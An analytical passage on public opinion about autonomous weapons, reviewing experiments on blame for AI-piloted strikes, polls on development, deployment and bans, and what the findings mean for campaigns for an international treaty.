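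The disagreement about blame may partly reflect whom respondents have in mind. An operator decides less as the machine takes over, but a commander still decides whether to send it. Kneer and Christen tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a story based on Sparrow's. A general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but the pilot kills surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions.

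Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI system, but held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI system. The difference was between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations in each country. They also held the AI system partly responsible, which Sparrow had expected people to resist, but blamed it less than a human pilot. The average responsibility they assigned to the general and pilot together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

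People in this experiment therefore still blamed someone. They shifted some of the blame to the commander and some to the machine, which on almost any philosophical account cannot deserve it. This does not refute Sparrow's argument, which concerns who can justly be blamed, but it helps explain why the responsibility gap worries philosophers more than it influenced the public's choice between drones.

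## Whether the findings undercut a public mandate for a ban

Stated error rates changed people's choice of drone far more than responsibility or dignity did. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore warn in *Algorithmic Aversion* that if autonomous weapons come to tell civilians from fighters more reliably than human-operated systems do, "the public will support them", so regulation "may be unsustainable in the long run". In their introduction, they say only that public demand for the weapons could increase.

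Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka do not conclude that regulation is pointless. They reason that autonomous weapons may never outperform human judgement, in which case the fear of error would remain justified. They also think part of the opposition does not depend on how well the weapons perform, because some respondents objected on principle to machines killing people.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend that campaigners balance safety arguments with moral ones. Warnings that autonomous weapons are unpredictable and indiscriminate may win support in the short run, but a campaign that relied on them would weaken as the technology improved. The researchers did not test any campaign messages, so this advice is an inference from what people chose and wrote. A campaigner who uses both arguments also has to explain why an accurate autonomous weapon would still be wrong, since safety warnings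 can lead people to judge the weapon by its error rate.

For a ban to become unsustainable in the way Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka fear, autonomous weapons would have to improve, and people would have to believe that they had. People's preference for the safer weapon would then have to turn into opposition to the treaty, and governments would have to act on that opposition. The experiment shows only how people choose between two weapons when given the error rates.

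### Disputed error rates

Nobody in the scenario questioned the stated error rates. In a real war, the army using the weapon would hold most of the evidence and would have reasons to report a low error rate. Critics could dispute which of the dead were civilians. Even an accurate figure might not apply elsewhere, because a system that performs well against vehicles in open country could do much worse in a village where fighters hide among residents. Rosendorf and colleagues note that machine learning systems make unforeseen mistakes and can operate incorrectly for long periods.

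The public is more likely to hear competing accounts than one agreed number. Jungherr and colleagues mention reports that AI helped select targets for American air strikes on Iran in 2026. According to some reports, AI let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, while reports of civilian casualties added to concern about algorithms in combat. Arguments about an autonomous weapon's record would probably look similar, although software that helps people select targets is not an autonomous weapon.

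Many Americans also distrust military AI to begin with. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. If experts disagreed about which weapon was safer, many people would probably keep assuming the autonomous one made more mistakes. But this might only delay the change Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka predict, because a convincing record over several years could persuade people.

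### Choosing a weapon and supporting a treaty

Supporting a treaty is different from choosing between drones, because a treaty would also restrict other countries' weapons. Someone who preferred the safer drone might still support a ban because they fear that machines making fast decisions could escalate a conflict by accident, or that other armies would use the weapons less carefully.

Some Americans seem to support both banning nuclear weapons and using them in some circumstances. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans backed a nuclear strike on Iran that would kill two million people to save 20,000 US soldiers. Yet Herzog, Baron and Gibbons found in 2022 that 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the UN treaty that prohibits them. If both figures describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans hold both views.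 The comparison is only partly encouraging for campaigners against autonomous weapons, because the United States has not joined the nuclear treaty despite public support for it.

*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), a survey of 2,500 Americans by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, provides closer evidence. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that rivals or allies were already developing them, but competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Americans may therefore want their country to keep up with others and still want limits that apply to every country.

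This is evidence, though not conclusive, against inferring that people who prefer a weapon would oppose a treaty. Cooperation to limit military AI could mean much less than a ban, and that study varied information about competition rather than civilian casualties. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did not ask their respondents about a treaty. Researchers could test the inference by giving people the same error rates and then asking whether their country should join a ban.

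In the Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, support for developing AI-enabled weapons rose from 39% to 53% when the question supposed that another country was developing them, Axios reports, and strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. A treaty would remove this competitive reason for building the weapons only if rivals joined and obeyed it.

At a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. It could do so because the talks are held under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus.

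### What recent polls asked

How large the mandate appears depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Few polls include a direct question about a treaty, and those about the weapons variously mention their development, their deployment or the principle of human control.

| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier European poll, from Human Rights Watch | Their country working for an international ban | 73% in favour, 13% against |
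| Gallup 2025, from Axios | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 39% in favour, 48% against |
| Gallup 2025, from Axios | The same, if another country were developing them | 53% in favour |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | Whether a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 79% agreed |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | What the US should do about AI-controlled weapons | 21% develop and deploy; 49% research but not deploy; 13% no research at all |
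| Morning Consult, February 2026 | Researching and developing them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even without deploying them | 71% agreed |

The three Morning Consult results come from the same people. A campaigner could cite the 79% who want a human to make the final decision, and a defence official could cite the 71% who want the United States to research and develop AI-controlled weapons. Both survey statements are easy to agree with, because the first mentions no military disadvantage to human control, and the second gives self-defence as a reason for the research and allows for never deploying the weapons.

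The question with several options is more informative because people had to choose between policies. On that question, 62% wanted either research without deployment or no research at all. That is substantial opposition to deployment, but most of these people would let the United States prepare to build the weapons. Support for deployment was 35% among Republicans and 16% among Democrats.

The strongest result for a ban comes from the European poll, whose respondents answered a direct question about one. Support ranged from 81% in Ireland to 60% in Finland, where 28% did not know. Respondents did not have to weigh a ban against what they might lose, such as a weapon that spared civilians or a defence against a country that refused to join. The poll is good evidence that people liked the idea of a ban, but weaker evidence that they would still support one if it meant giving up such things.

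In September and October 2024, Ipsos surveyed 20,025 adults in 27 countries for Lex International, an advocacy group. Its announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method but gives no results. The survey covered both the development and the use of the weapons, whereas the earlier Ipsos polls asked about their use in war. A person might approve of developing a weapon as a precaution and still oppose using it, so even if the results were available, they could not simply be compared with the earlier 61%.

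### Differences hidden by averages

Because each person read only one version of the scenario, the main experiment shows how much the groups differed, but not which people would change their minds. The average could shift a lot even if a minority would never accept an autonomous weapon. That minority could sustain a long campaign for a ban if its members cared more about the issue than everyone else.

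Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, offer a way to tell such people apart. They argue that the stability of someone's attitude depends on moral conviction, the sense that the issue is a matter of right and wrong, and on whether the person is concerned with the weapon's inherent characteristics or with the outcomes of using it. Their evidence comes from two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans.

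Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of reasoning. In a 2020 draft, also called *Morally Opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey named four types of reaction, which seem to fit the published version as follows:

| | Concerned with the weapon itself | Concerned with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong moral conviction** | Moral instinct | Moral outcome |
| **Weak moral conviction** | Technology sceptics | Operational outcome |

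Strong moral feeling about autonomous weapons does not guarantee lasting support for a ban. People in the "moral instinct" group object to the weapons regardless of how well they perform, so lower error rates should make little difference to them. Those in the "moral outcome" group may feel just as strongly, but their concern is civilian deaths. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, this group might come to think it wrong not to use them.

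Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was widespread, that people opposed autonomous weapons for different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. These results support the main finding of Rosendorf and colleagues but suggest that the shift they measured would not extend to everyone. The results also give some support to their advice, since safety arguments and moral arguments may persuade different people.

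The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which Ipsos carried out between January and March 2026, shows how far people's general principles can differ from their judgements about a particular weapon. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all" appropriate) to 7 ("completely" appropriate). The least accepted use in every country was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The table compares its average rating with that of AI that suggests attack options during combat, and with agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

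| Country | Fully autonomous defence system | AI suggests attack options | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.45 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.58 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.83 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 4.93 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 4.93 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.12 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.40 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.28 | 5.71 |

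Average acceptance of the autonomous system was slightly above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, in every country except the United Kingdom. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Yet people in all nine countries agreed, often strongly, that machines should never make such decisions. Many respondents evidently endorsed the principle and still accepted a system that appears to violate it.

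The system's defensive role probably explains part of this, and the question mentions neither civilians nor mistakes. Unlike Rosendorf's respondents, these respondents did not have to choose between the system and a human operator. The ratings show that many people can tolerate an autonomous weapon in a favourable setting, but not that they would prefer it to a weapon under human control.

An average near the midpoint can also look like indifference when people actually disagree. The American ratings of the autonomous system had a standard deviation of 1.97, almost exactly what it would be if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. For the six uses combined, differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and differences between people within the same country accounted for the rest.

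The averages also leave out people who answered "cannot assess", whose share ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated, so the ratings in the table may slightly overstate acceptance. The "cannot assess" answers also suggest that many people have not yet formed a firm opinion that could serve as a mandate for either side.

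Public opinion of autonomous weapons may eventually depend on people's views of AI in general, as well as on the weapons' record. The belief that AI benefits society predicted acceptance of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition did. The survey cannot show that one attitude causes the other, but if one does, support for a ban could rise or fall with people's everyday experience of AI, even if the weapons became no more accurate.
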